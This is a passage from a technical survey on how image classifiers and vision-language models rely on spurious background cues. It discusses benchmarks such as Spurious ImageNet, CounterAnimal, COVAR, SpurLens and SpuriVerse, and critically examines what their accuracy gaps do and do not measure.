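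Some scores fall below 0.5. The adversarially trained network scored 0.279 on flagpole, so it usually gave a picture of a flag without a pole a higher probability of "flagpole" than it gave a photograph of a real flagpole. The choice of pictures probably contributed, because Neuhaus and colleagues picked ones with an especially strong cue, and the cue may be weak or missing in an ordinary photograph of a flagpole.

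A high AUC can mislead too, since AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every feeder got 0.85 and every bird 0.90, the AUC would be 1, yet the classifier would label every feeder a hummingbird. Something similar happened with "quill", whose cue is handwriting. A ConvNeXt with an AUC of 0.93 still classified most of the cue-only pictures as quills (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). These error rates don't estimate how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use, because the dataset includes only pictures that at least two classifiers got wrong.

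### What larger training sets change

Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes had average AUCs between 0.63 and 0.88. Neuhaus and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, before and after further training on the 1,000-class version.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
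| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| Swin-L | – | 0.898 | 0.820 |

Pretraining on the larger set raised the score of every network in the table that has a figure for comparison. Further training on ImageNet reduced that gain for the first three. The paper also reports a loss for Swin, but its results show both Swin networks improving by 0.07 to 0.08.

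The labels may matter more than the number of pictures. ImageNet-21k has separate labels for flag, bird feeder and eucalyptus (a cue for koala), so training on it penalises a network for confusing the cue with the object. Training on unlabelled or loosely labelled pictures helps less consistently. A ResNet-50 also trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 0.850, against 0.851 for one trained on ImageNet alone, though two related networks benefited from the extra photographs. CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a web collection of captioned pictures, and then on ImageNet scored between 0.858 and 0.912, no better than the networks first trained on ImageNet-21k.

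The split into components also suggests a repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It cancels a spurious component whenever that component would raise the score of its class:

repaired f_k(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious components

This method needs no retraining. It raised the adversarially trained network's average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. For other networks, the researchers had to estimate matching components, and the gains were mostly small, such as from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L.

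The same components had selected the test pictures, so the researchers also gathered 30 cue-only photographs without using any network. The repair reduced the errors on these photographs from 21 to 7.

*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) uses an image generator instead of searching for photographs. Its cue-only pictures fooled four classifiers more often than Spurious ImageNet's photographs did, in every class tested except flagpole. However, the pictures are artificial, so part of the objection to edited images applies to them too.

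### Sorting a class's own pictures

Wang and colleagues didn't need new photographs. They began with the *Salient ImageNet* annotations for all 1,000 classes, in which people had marked 630 neurons as spurious for a class, spread over 357 classes. They then gave every picture a spuriosity score for its class:

spuriosity(x) = average over the spurious neurons i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is neuron i's activation on picture x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activations over the class. If a class has two spurious neurons, and a picture's activation is two standard deviations above the mean for the first and one standard deviation below the mean for the second, the picture scores (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

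ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the ten with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Wang and colleagues measured this gap for 89 models, and all of them did worse on the low-spuriosity pictures, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on average.

Models that do well on high-ranked pictures usually do well on low-ranked ones too. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a line β that predicts the second accuracy from the first, and measured how far each model lies above or below it:

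effective robustness = accuracy on low-ranked pictures − β(accuracy on high-ranked pictures)

If models with 90% accuracy on high-ranked pictures typically get 70% on low-ranked ones, a model that gets 90% on the high-ranked pictures and 76% on the low-ranked ones has an effective robustness of 6 points.

CLIP, used without further training, had the highest effective robustness, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had found a similar pattern with other changes in the data. Among accurate models, those that were more robust than their standard accuracy predicted were mainly models trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, although some models trained on extra data showed no advantage.

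The comparison may overstate CLIP's advantage. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor baseline for models trained on other pictures. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that covered the models' different training data, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. Wang and colleagues' line has a similar weakness, because its high- and low-ranked pictures both come from ImageNet.

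The low result for adversarially trained networks might also be partly due to the ranking, which uses the neurons of an adversarially trained network. These networks had scored low in the noise tests on RIVAL10 too, but so had CLIP.

### Data or architecture?

Wang and colleagues compared the models' gaps class by class and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. (The main text and the chart of correlations give this figure as r, but one appendix gives it as r².) They conclude from this that a model's reliance on spurious cues depends far more on its training data than on how it is trained.

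Two other results fit that view. A ResNet-50 and a small DeiT lost accuracy on much the same features when individual features were greyed, blurred or scrambled, with a correlation of 0.72. Zero-shot CLIP, which was trained on different images, had the lowest correlations with the other models.

But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If one model's gaps in three classes are 40, 20 and 10 points and another's are 20, 10 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the first model's gaps are twice as large. Training does seem to affect the size of the gaps, as it did for the three transformers with the same architecture that Kang and colleagues compared. On Spurious ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 0.851 and a ResNet-101 scored 0.748, although both were trained on the same 1,000 classes and had similar ordinary accuracy. That difference is about as large as ConvNeXt-L's gain from ImageNet-21k.

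The shared test photographs could also produce some of the correlation. Every model's gap in a class comes from the same 20 photographs. If one of the top ten has a wrong label, nearly every model gets it wrong, and all their gaps shrink by ten points. This would happen even if the ranking were random. The small number of photographs per class also complicates a second finding, that the gaps' variance was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models. Each class average uses 20 photographs and each model average uses 7,140, so chance alone would make the class averages more variable.

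The safest reading is that training data largely determines which classes have strong cues, while the training procedure and architecture affect how much a model relies on them. Even the evidence for the claim about data comes mainly from models that were all trained on ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the same networks with different training sets, which gives more direct evidence that data matters.

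### Missing cues or harder pictures

A random ranking would produce gaps averaging about zero, so the low-ranked pictures must be harder for some systematic reason. But the ranking alone can't show that the reason is the missing cue. An otter on land may also be further away or half hidden, so the missing water may not be the only reason for an error.

Wrong labels are a less likely explanation, at least in the classes Wang and colleagues checked. In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning models did worse when the cue was strong. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-ranked pictures. Many of these prominently show a whole car, and ImageNet has several labels for cars. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked pictures contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. Ambiguous labels therefore lowered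 accuracy on the high-ranked pictures in those classes. These counts don't cover the classes with positive gaps, which are the majority.

Retraining gives some further evidence. The researchers retrained the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures from each class. The Hard ImageNet experiments similarly used rankings to choose pictures for deep feature reweighting. The spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random pictures didn't close the gap. Retraining on pictures that the model had got wrong closed it only slightly and lowered accuracy more.

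If the low-ranked pictures were merely difficult or mislabelled, they should have worked about as badly as the model's own errors. However, the gap shrank partly because accuracy dropped on high-ranked pictures, and the researchers stopped training as soon as the gap fell below 5 points.

### Disputed labels and missed cues

Both methods rely on people to decide what is spurious, and people can disagree. For Alpine ibex, three annotators judged that one neuron responded to the mountains and two that it responded to the animal, so the majority vote made it a spurious feature. For "groom", four neurons responded to nearly the same pictures, yet the annotators voted three of them spurious and one core. Neuhaus and colleagues required two people to agree, which avoids split votes but leaves out cues that only one of them recognises.

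Both methods also find their cues using an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues defend using a single network by arguing that nearly all models will learn the most predictive patterns, but they acknowledge that a single network finds only some of the cues.

The search can miss cues that the network uses. For 46 of Spurious ImageNet's 100 classes, the *Salient ImageNet* annotations list no spurious feature. When Neuhaus and colleagues analysed Singla and Feizi's own network, they found the bird-feeder cue, which the top five neurons for hummingbird had not revealed. The rankings also leave out any cue the search misses, so a class without a measured gap may still have a strong cue.

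The source network doesn't have to be trained on the pictures being studied, though. Wang and colleagues kept its features fixed, trained a new final layer on the CelebA hair-colour task, and found neurons that seemed to respond to skin colour. Earlier work with CelebA had concentrated on gender. In another collection of faces, Wang and colleagues found that suits and ties were associated with men and the colour pink with women.

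### Looking for cues inside CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched CLIP itself for unexpected features. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for a text label. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the picture's numbers as a combination of at most 64 components from a stock of 30,000. Some of these components respond to recognisable patterns, such as clip art or watermarks. They estimated each component's contribution to a match as

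R_j ≈ a_j × ∂y/∂a_j

where a_j is the component's activation and y is the strength of the match between picture and label. This approximates how much the match would weaken without the component.

Next, they looked for pictures that matched a label strongly but didn't belong to the class. They flagged a component if its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the class, then inspected the flagged cases by hand. Many of the failures came from language; for instance, CLIP can match "crane" with either the bird or the machine.

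Dreyer and colleagues tested spurious cues using cases from their own search and 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. As in Spurious ImageNet, the score was an AUC for separating pictures of real objects from misleading ones. CLIP scored higher when it matched pictures to text labels than when a simple classifier trained on ImageNet labels used its image features. Larger CLIP models also scored higher than smaller ones.

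Adding descriptions and standard phrases to the labels raised the AUC for ambiguous words by 0.151 but barely changed it for spurious cues (−0.005, standard error 0.012). A longer label can specify which kind of crane is meant, but it doesn't seem to stop CLIP from responding to a spurious cue such as a feeder.

Some of the simple classifier's reliance on the cues must have come from the ImageNet labels, since the image features were the same. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that CLIP lost much of its effective robustness when given a final layer trained on ImageNet. But the 50 cues came from an ImageNet network, so the test may miss cues that CLIP learned from captioned web pictures. CounterAnimal addresses that gap with a dataset built around CLIP's own errors.

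Other recent work reuses Spurious ImageNet's list of classes without its pictures. Hosseini and colleagues applied their own cue rankings to the 100 classes, with models including Qwen3.5. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) includes the same classes among 380 object types. Its search of a web collection found more than 950,000 pictures in which one of three vision-language models wrongly reported seeing the object. In one group, the model reported leopards in photographs of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. The search kept only failures, so the total isn't an error rate. An automatic detector, rather than a person, checked that the object was absent.

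Dreyer and colleagues also used their method on a medical version of CLIP, to which they added a simple classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. Two of the components that most influenced "not melanoma" predictions responded to red or pink backgrounds. To test this cue, the researchers edited the pictures to add red. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained another classifier while randomly varying CLIP's features along the direction that corresponds to redness. Adding red lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points.

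## Vision-language models and the dispute over CounterAnimal

A person can look through ImageNet's hummingbird pictures to find out how often they show a feeder. This is rarely possible with the training data of a vision-language model. CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, or billions in some versions. OpenAI has not released the pictures it used to train the original CLIP. Other developers have trained their own versions on LAION, which is public, but its captions are not class labels and nobody has recorded what is in each background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotating data on this scale for every possible cue is impractical.

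Researchers therefore have to discover the cues from how the models behave. They can compare a model's accuracy on different backgrounds, work backwards from its errors, or ask a language model which cues are likely. These searches also turn up failures with other causes. Dreyer and colleagues found more than 220 failures in CLIP, which were of four kinds: spurious cues, ambiguous words, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the picture. The dispute over CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, is about how to tell which errors come from the background.

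### How CounterAnimal sorts its photographs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal because earlier benchmarks tested for cues that ImageNet networks had learned. (Qizhou Wang, the first author, is not the Wang who worked on *Spuriosity Rankings*.) For animals on ImageNet's class list, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. They removed pictures that were mislabeled or damaged, pictures with more than one class of animal, and pictures in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They gave each background one of 14 labels, such as snow, grass, sky or human, and left out photographs that were hard to label.

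The researchers used a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to choose which backgrounds to compare. The model matched each photograph against 1,000 captions, each consisting of "A photo of" and an ImageNet class name. The researchers kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the common group and the one with the lowest became the counter group. One version of the paper calls these groups "easy" and "hard", which describes the selection more accurately. The resulting dataset has 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs of 45 animals.

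The model's accuracy for polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures it was 87.8% in the sky and 41.8% in trees, and for dung beetles it was 56.9% on earth and 17.0% on a person's hand.

Picking the best and worst backgrounds inflates the gap for the model used to pick them. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every background, and an animal has five backgrounds with 146 photographs each, the average group size in CounterAnimal. Chance alone would put about nine points between the best and worst backgrounds, so the five-point threshold does little to exclude chance differences. But the model used to pick CounterAnimal's backgrounds has an average gap of 30 points, far too large for chance to explain.

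### The gaps and the comparison with ImageNet networks

The table shows some of the results. All the networks except ConvNeXt are vision transformers (ViT). B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. DataComp and DFN are caption collections heavily filtered for quality.

| Network | Training data | Common | Counter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M captions | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
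| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's captions | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captions | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN captions | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captions | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp captions | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

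The first row shows the model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the groups, which has the largest gap of the CLIP models they tested. The others lost between 9.4 and 24.2 points, so the pattern isn't limited to one model. Larger CLIP models and those trained on filtered captions had smaller gaps, but just adding more captions made little difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal captures cues that CLIP models learn in general, and that ImageNet networks are more robust to them. This reverses the usual finding that CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures better. The reversal is clear among networks of the same design, where every ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 trained on captions had a larger gap than the one trained on ImageNet.

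The reversal is less clear for networks with similar accuracy on the common photographs. VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, scored 73.4% on them and had a gap of 17.3 points, slightly larger than the 16.5-point gap of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt-L and the CLIP model trained on DataComp both scored about 89%, and their gaps differed by less than two points.

The selection is also biased against CLIP, because the counter group consists of backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. Wang and colleagues say they intended this bias. Spurious ImageNet has the opposite bias, since its cues came from an ImageNet network. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses that ImageNet-based tests miss, but it can't show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds overall.

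### Why captions may not help

One might expect captions to teach a model more about objects than bare labels do. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical argument that they needn't. In their simplified model, a picture belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1, and has a background typical of class a. The two match in a share p of the training pictures. The model learns from two noisy signals, which come from bell curves:

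object signal: mean y, standard deviation σ_obj

background signal: mean μa, standard deviation σ_bg

A larger μ means a stronger background signal. The theorem covers cases in which p is close to 1, the background signal is less noisy than the object signal, and μ is at least (σ_obj² + 2) / 2. With enough data, the error on pictures whose background suggests the wrong class is then at least about

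1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ_obj² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ_obj²)² σ_obj² + (2μp − 1)² σ_bg²)

and Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below κ.

For example, if σ_obj = 1, σ_bg = 0.5, μ = 2 and p is almost 1, then κ = −1 / 2.5 = −0.4, and the model gets at least about 66% of these pictures wrong. Its accuracy is at least about 98% when the background matches, according to a companion formula.

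The theorem assumes that the background is a stronger and cleaner signal than the object, so it shows that training on captions can fail in this way, but not that CLIP does. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, where each kind had its own colour in 80% of the training pictures. Fine-tuning CLIP on captions made it no more robust than fine-tuning its image encoder by ordinary ERM, even when the captions named the background colour.

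### What an accuracy gap contains

Wang and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds. But the photographs in the two groups show different animals, in different poses and at different distances. Writing A for accuracy, the gap is the sum of two parts:

background effect = A(common animals, common backgrounds) − A(common animals, counter backgrounds)

difficulty of the animals = A(common animals, counter backgrounds) − A(counter animals, counter backgrounds)

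Here "common animals" means the individual animals in the common photographs, exactly as they appear there. CounterAnimal has no pictures of these animals on counter backgrounds, so it can measure only the sum, not the separate parts.

Much of the accuracy gap could come from differences other than background, such as pose. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded. Similarly, flamingos stand in water and fly in the sky. A model that ignored backgrounds could still show a gap if it classified one pose less accurately than the other. The same problem affects any comparison of unedited photographs, including the rankings of ImageNet pictures by spuriosity.

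### Removing the background

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) by isolating the animal. Their method, OCCAM, uses a segmentation model to outline every object in a photograph without naming it. It then makes a separate picture of each object by greying out everything else, cropping to a square around the object and enlarging the result. CLIP classifies these pictures, and OCCAM keeps the answer for the one most likely to show the main object. If the gap came only from backgrounds, removing them should eliminate it.

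The gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but barely changed for two other CLIP models, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN. (Wang and colleagues report 9.4 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN, so the two evaluations must differ.) Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to the gap but may not be its main cause, and that the common photographs may simply be easier.

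OCCAM chose the object by checking which picture gave the highest probability for the true label, which a real classifier couldn't do. This gives the model several attempts at each photograph. Since the counter group has more errors to correct, the extra attempts could narrow the gap even if removing the background didn't help. However, a version that chose by the certainty of five CLIP models, without using the label, left a gap of 8.8 points, so using the label made little difference here.

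Cropping is harder to rule out. If the animals in the counter photographs are smaller, cropping would enlarge them, which would also narrow the gap, and the background would account for less than the missing 6.5 points. There could also be an error in the other direction if the segmentation model outlines animals less accurately on counter backgrounds, for example when a beetle is on a hand, because poor outlines could then be causing some of the remaining 8.5 points.

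The paper also cites AlphaCLIP, whose gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP receives the outline as an extra input and the background remains in the image.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent if the counter animals are about 8 to 10 points harder for these large models. The background would then account for the other 5 to 7 points of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and for almost none of the DataComp version's 9.4-point gap. On that reading, filtered training data did reduce reliance on backgrounds, and the raw gap understates the improvement. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of models, and the difficulty may differ between them.

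### Locating the cause of each error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors one at a time, to see whether CLIP had used the animal or the background. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), sorts the patches of a picture into groups with similar content, such as water, sky or feathers. It then blocks each group in turn, so that CLIP's summary of the picture can't draw on it. The importance of group k is its share of the total loss:

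w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

Here s is the similarity between the whole picture and the class name, and s_k is the similarity with group k blocked.

CCI's maps seem to find regions that matter. When the researchers gradually replaced the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet pictures with noise, CLIP's accuracy fell faster with CCI's rankings than with those of any earlier method they tried. To classify an error, they compared the map for the wrong answer with outlines of the foreground and background, and called the error background-driven if the map overlapped mainly with the background.

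CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background. The paper does not make clear whether these are shares of the photographs or of the errors. They are almost certainly shares of the errors, because the same analysis puts fine-grained confusion (mistaking an animal for one that looks similar, such as a jaguar for a cheetah) at 60.4% on CounterAnimal, and CLIP misclassified less than half of the photographs in each group.

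Background-driven errors therefore occur on about 2.0% of the easy photographs (0.321 × 6.23%) and 3.4% of the hard ones (0.466 × 7.26%). This difference accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. If 6.23% and 7.26% were instead shares of all photographs, the difference would be 1.0 point. Either way, errors of this kind explain very little of the gap.

Backgrounds could still explain much of it, because background and fine-grained confusion can both contribute to the same error. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". CCI would highlight the bear, so the error would count as fine-grained confusion. But a snowy background might have changed the label to "polar bear". In that case, the missing snow caused the error even though CCI highlighted the bear.

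When the background helps a model, the benefit appears in correct answers to easy photographs, and the error count leaves those out. Agarwal and colleagues give an example, a water ouzel that CLIP identified correctly from the water around it. To estimate how much backgrounds contribute to the gap, they would need to know how many correct answers would change with a different background.

Other choices in the analysis also lower the count. The foreground outlines include any prominent object, so an error caused by a bucket beside an animal would count as foreground-driven, although the bucket is context. CCI also blocks only one group of patches at a time. If water and reeds both suggest a duck, blocking either one may have little effect. Deleting single tokens has the same weakness with large cues.

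To identify fine-grained confusion, the researchers gave GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted animals, without the photograph, and asked whether the two look alike. Its answers could indicate that a jaguar resembles a cheetah, but not whether that resemblance caused a particular error.

### Editing the background: COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, that varies the background while keeping the object. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including zebra, submarine and cauliflower, and used an image generator, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a snowy landscape, a living room and a railway track. They then varied the viewpoint, size, position and orientation of the objects, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

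Changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. The drop was almost zero for a few classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of the errors clearly came from the scenery. CLIP often labeled objects on railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever they were.

The 23.8-point difference is between edited and untouched pictures, so it includes any damage from the editing. The researchers prompted Emu2 to leave the object unchanged, but a generator can alter an animal's coat or outline while redrawing the scene. ImageNet-9's background gap reduces this problem by comparing two sets of pasted pictures. COVAR could support a similar comparison, because some of its settings suit some of its objects. For example, Emu2 edited both the pictures of sharks in the ocean and those of sharks in living rooms, so the difference in accuracy between them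 would be a better estimate of the background's effect.

COVAR can also be used to check the error analysis. CLIP got 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds wrong, and CCI attributed 15.6% of those errors to the background. Those errors make up about 7.5% of the pictures, but accuracy had fallen by 23.8 points when the backgrounds were changed. Either the editing itself caused much of that drop, which would weaken COVAR, or CCI misses many errors that a different background would have prevented, which would weaken the case against CounterAnimal, or both.

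Shrinking the objects raised the background's share of this model's errors to 33.9%. CLIP may well rely more on the surroundings when an object is smaller, but blur in the maps also matters more for small objects, as it did on Hard ImageNet.

The paper also concludes that larger models are not necessarily less reliant on backgrounds. Its evidence is the share of each model's errors that were background-driven, which can rise simply because a model makes fewer errors of other kinds. With new backgrounds, this share was 17.8% for the largest model, ViT-bigG, and 14.0% for OpenAI's small ViT-B/32. But the larger model made slightly fewer background-driven errors as a share of all pictures, 6.8% against 7.3%.

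### What CounterAnimal still supports

Wang and colleagues can still claim that CLIP models do considerably worse on the counter photographs, because the two later papers found the same drop. This warning is useful to someone who wants to use CLIP to identify vultures in trees, whether the drop is caused by the trees or by the birds' folded wings.

They can also claim that backgrounds contribute for at least some models. Removing the background closed more than two-fifths of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, though the crop may account for some of that improvement. *SwordBench* (2026), which experiments on CounterAnimal's photographs, describes the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its answers partly on the background. The evidence supports this claim of partial reliance, but not a stronger one.

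However, the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a model relies on backgrounds, and comparing two models' gaps doesn't show which relies on them more. A 10-point gap could come entirely from animals that are harder to recognize, as Rubinstein and colleagues' results suggest for the DataComp model.

### Finding cues for models that answer questions

The classifiers tested on CounterAnimal choose from a list of names. Models that accept a picture and a written question can be tested in other ways, but Wang and colleagues also gave two of them, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, a list of 20 names for each photograph. Their gaps were only 8.3 and 10.0 points, but their accuracy on the common photographs was also low, at 48.0% and 40.1%. The gaps were therefore 17% and 25% of that accuracy, compared with 18% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which had a 15-point gap.

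SpurLens, which Hosseini and colleagues also ran on Hard ImageNet, finds cues using suggestions from GPT-4 and scores from an object detector. GPT-4 suggests 32 possible cues for each object, and filters then remove parts of the object, such as a laptop's screen, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight. The model under test answers three versions of the question "Is the object in the picture?", which reduces the effect of the wording.

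The detector was reasonably reliable. In a sample of its results, people agreed about whether the cue was present 93% of the time for COCO and 90% for ImageNet.

SpurLens measures two gaps. The recognition gap uses pictures that contain the object, and the hallucination gap uses pictures that don't:

recognition gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

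Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times as likely to report a hydrant that wasn't there if the picture showed a street. The table gives averages over the 100 ImageNet classes in Spurious ImageNet and the everyday objects in COCO.

| Model | Recognition gap, ImageNet | Recognition gap, COCO | False "yes" with and without the cue, ImageNet | False "yes" with and without the cue, COCO |
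|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.7 | 15.2 | 12.1%, 0.5% | 13.5%, 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 18.8%, 1.9% | 6.8%, 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 | 20.4 | 5.2%, 0.2% | 11.2%, 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 18.4%, 1.0% | 21.8%, 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.0%, 0.5% | 18.1%, 3.8% |

The paper says that on ImageNet the cue made false answers at least 18 times as common. That is true of four models, but the ratio for Qwen3.5 is about 10. The ratios are large partly because the models almost never report an absent object when there is no cue. They still answered correctly in most cases when the cue was present.

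Some answers counted as false may be correct. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a picture from another class can contain the object unlabeled, and this is more likely when the object's usual surroundings are present. Hosseini and colleagues knew of this problem in COCO and excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because they often appear there without a label. For ImageNet, they relied on the class labels. The recognition gap, like CounterAnimal's, may also partly reflect differences in how hard the objects are to see.

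Deleting the object from a picture avoids the problem of unlabelled objects. Hosseini and colleagues removed the image tokens for objects in COCO, as they had done with Hard ImageNet. Depending on the model, the answer was still "yes" for 35% to 40% of pictures with a strong cue and 15% to 16% of those with a weak one. The strong cue thus added about 20 points, more than on Hard ImageNet. Some "yes" answers don't depend on what is in the picture, since Qwen2-VL also gave that answer for 5.5% of completely black images.

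### From real errors to test questions

SpurLens can only find cues that GPT-4 suggests. Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse from real mistakes instead. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious cue. It picked 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those.

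For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. For a question about the weather on a sunny day, for instance, the cue might be an open umbrella, which suggests rain. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 questions, each with its original picture, called the anchor, and the ten generated pictures with the cue.

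The paired pictures are an advantage over CounterAnimal because they test whether the suspected cue causes the error. But the threshold is lenient. Suppose the cue has no effect and a model gets each picture right half the time. The model would still get at least three fewer right on the ten pictures with the cue than on the ten without it in about 13% of cases. With three models making independent errors, roughly a third of such questions would pass. The models' errors are probably not independent, and many questions are easier or harder than this, but some of the 124 cues may have been included by chance.

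The 124 questions are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. That share doesn't measure how often cues mislead the model, because the procedure discards every error whose cause was unclear to GPT-4o or the reviewers.

Yang and colleagues also use the word "spurious" broadly. Their largest category, 37% of the questions, is visual predominance, where a model describes the most noticeable thing in the picture and misses what the question is about. Another category is resemblance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person. Neither kind of error necessarily involves a cue that predicted the answer in training. The category of objects that tend to appear together, such as ski poles and skis, fits the usual meaning of "spurious" better and makes up 33% of the questions.

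Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. This table shows some of them, along with their accuracy on ordinary questions from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Anchors | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
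| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the anchors, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. GPT-4o was bound to score low because every anchor is a question it had already got wrong. The other models' low scores are more informative because they suggest that models from different developers tend to choose the same wrong answers.

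The difference between ordinary questions and anchors ranges from 35 to 67 points across the 15 models, but it does not measure the effect of the cues, because the way the anchors were selected makes them harder. A fairer measure would compare the generated pictures with and without the cue, which are designed to differ mainly in the cue. Yang and colleagues used that comparison to choose the questions, but their main results compare the pictures with ordinary questions.

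These results are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use. The newest model in either study, Qwen3.5, has nine billion parameters and dates from February 2026, and the newest models in SpuriVerse are from 2025. But newer models may not have smaller gaps. Qwen3.5 had larger gaps than Qwen2-VL on ImageNet and smaller ones on COCO. This comparison is rough because SpurLens picks different cues for each model.

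### Does training on cues teach models to ignore them?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy on the held-out anchors and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2, anchors | Llama-3.2, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL, anchors | Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
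| Anchors | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

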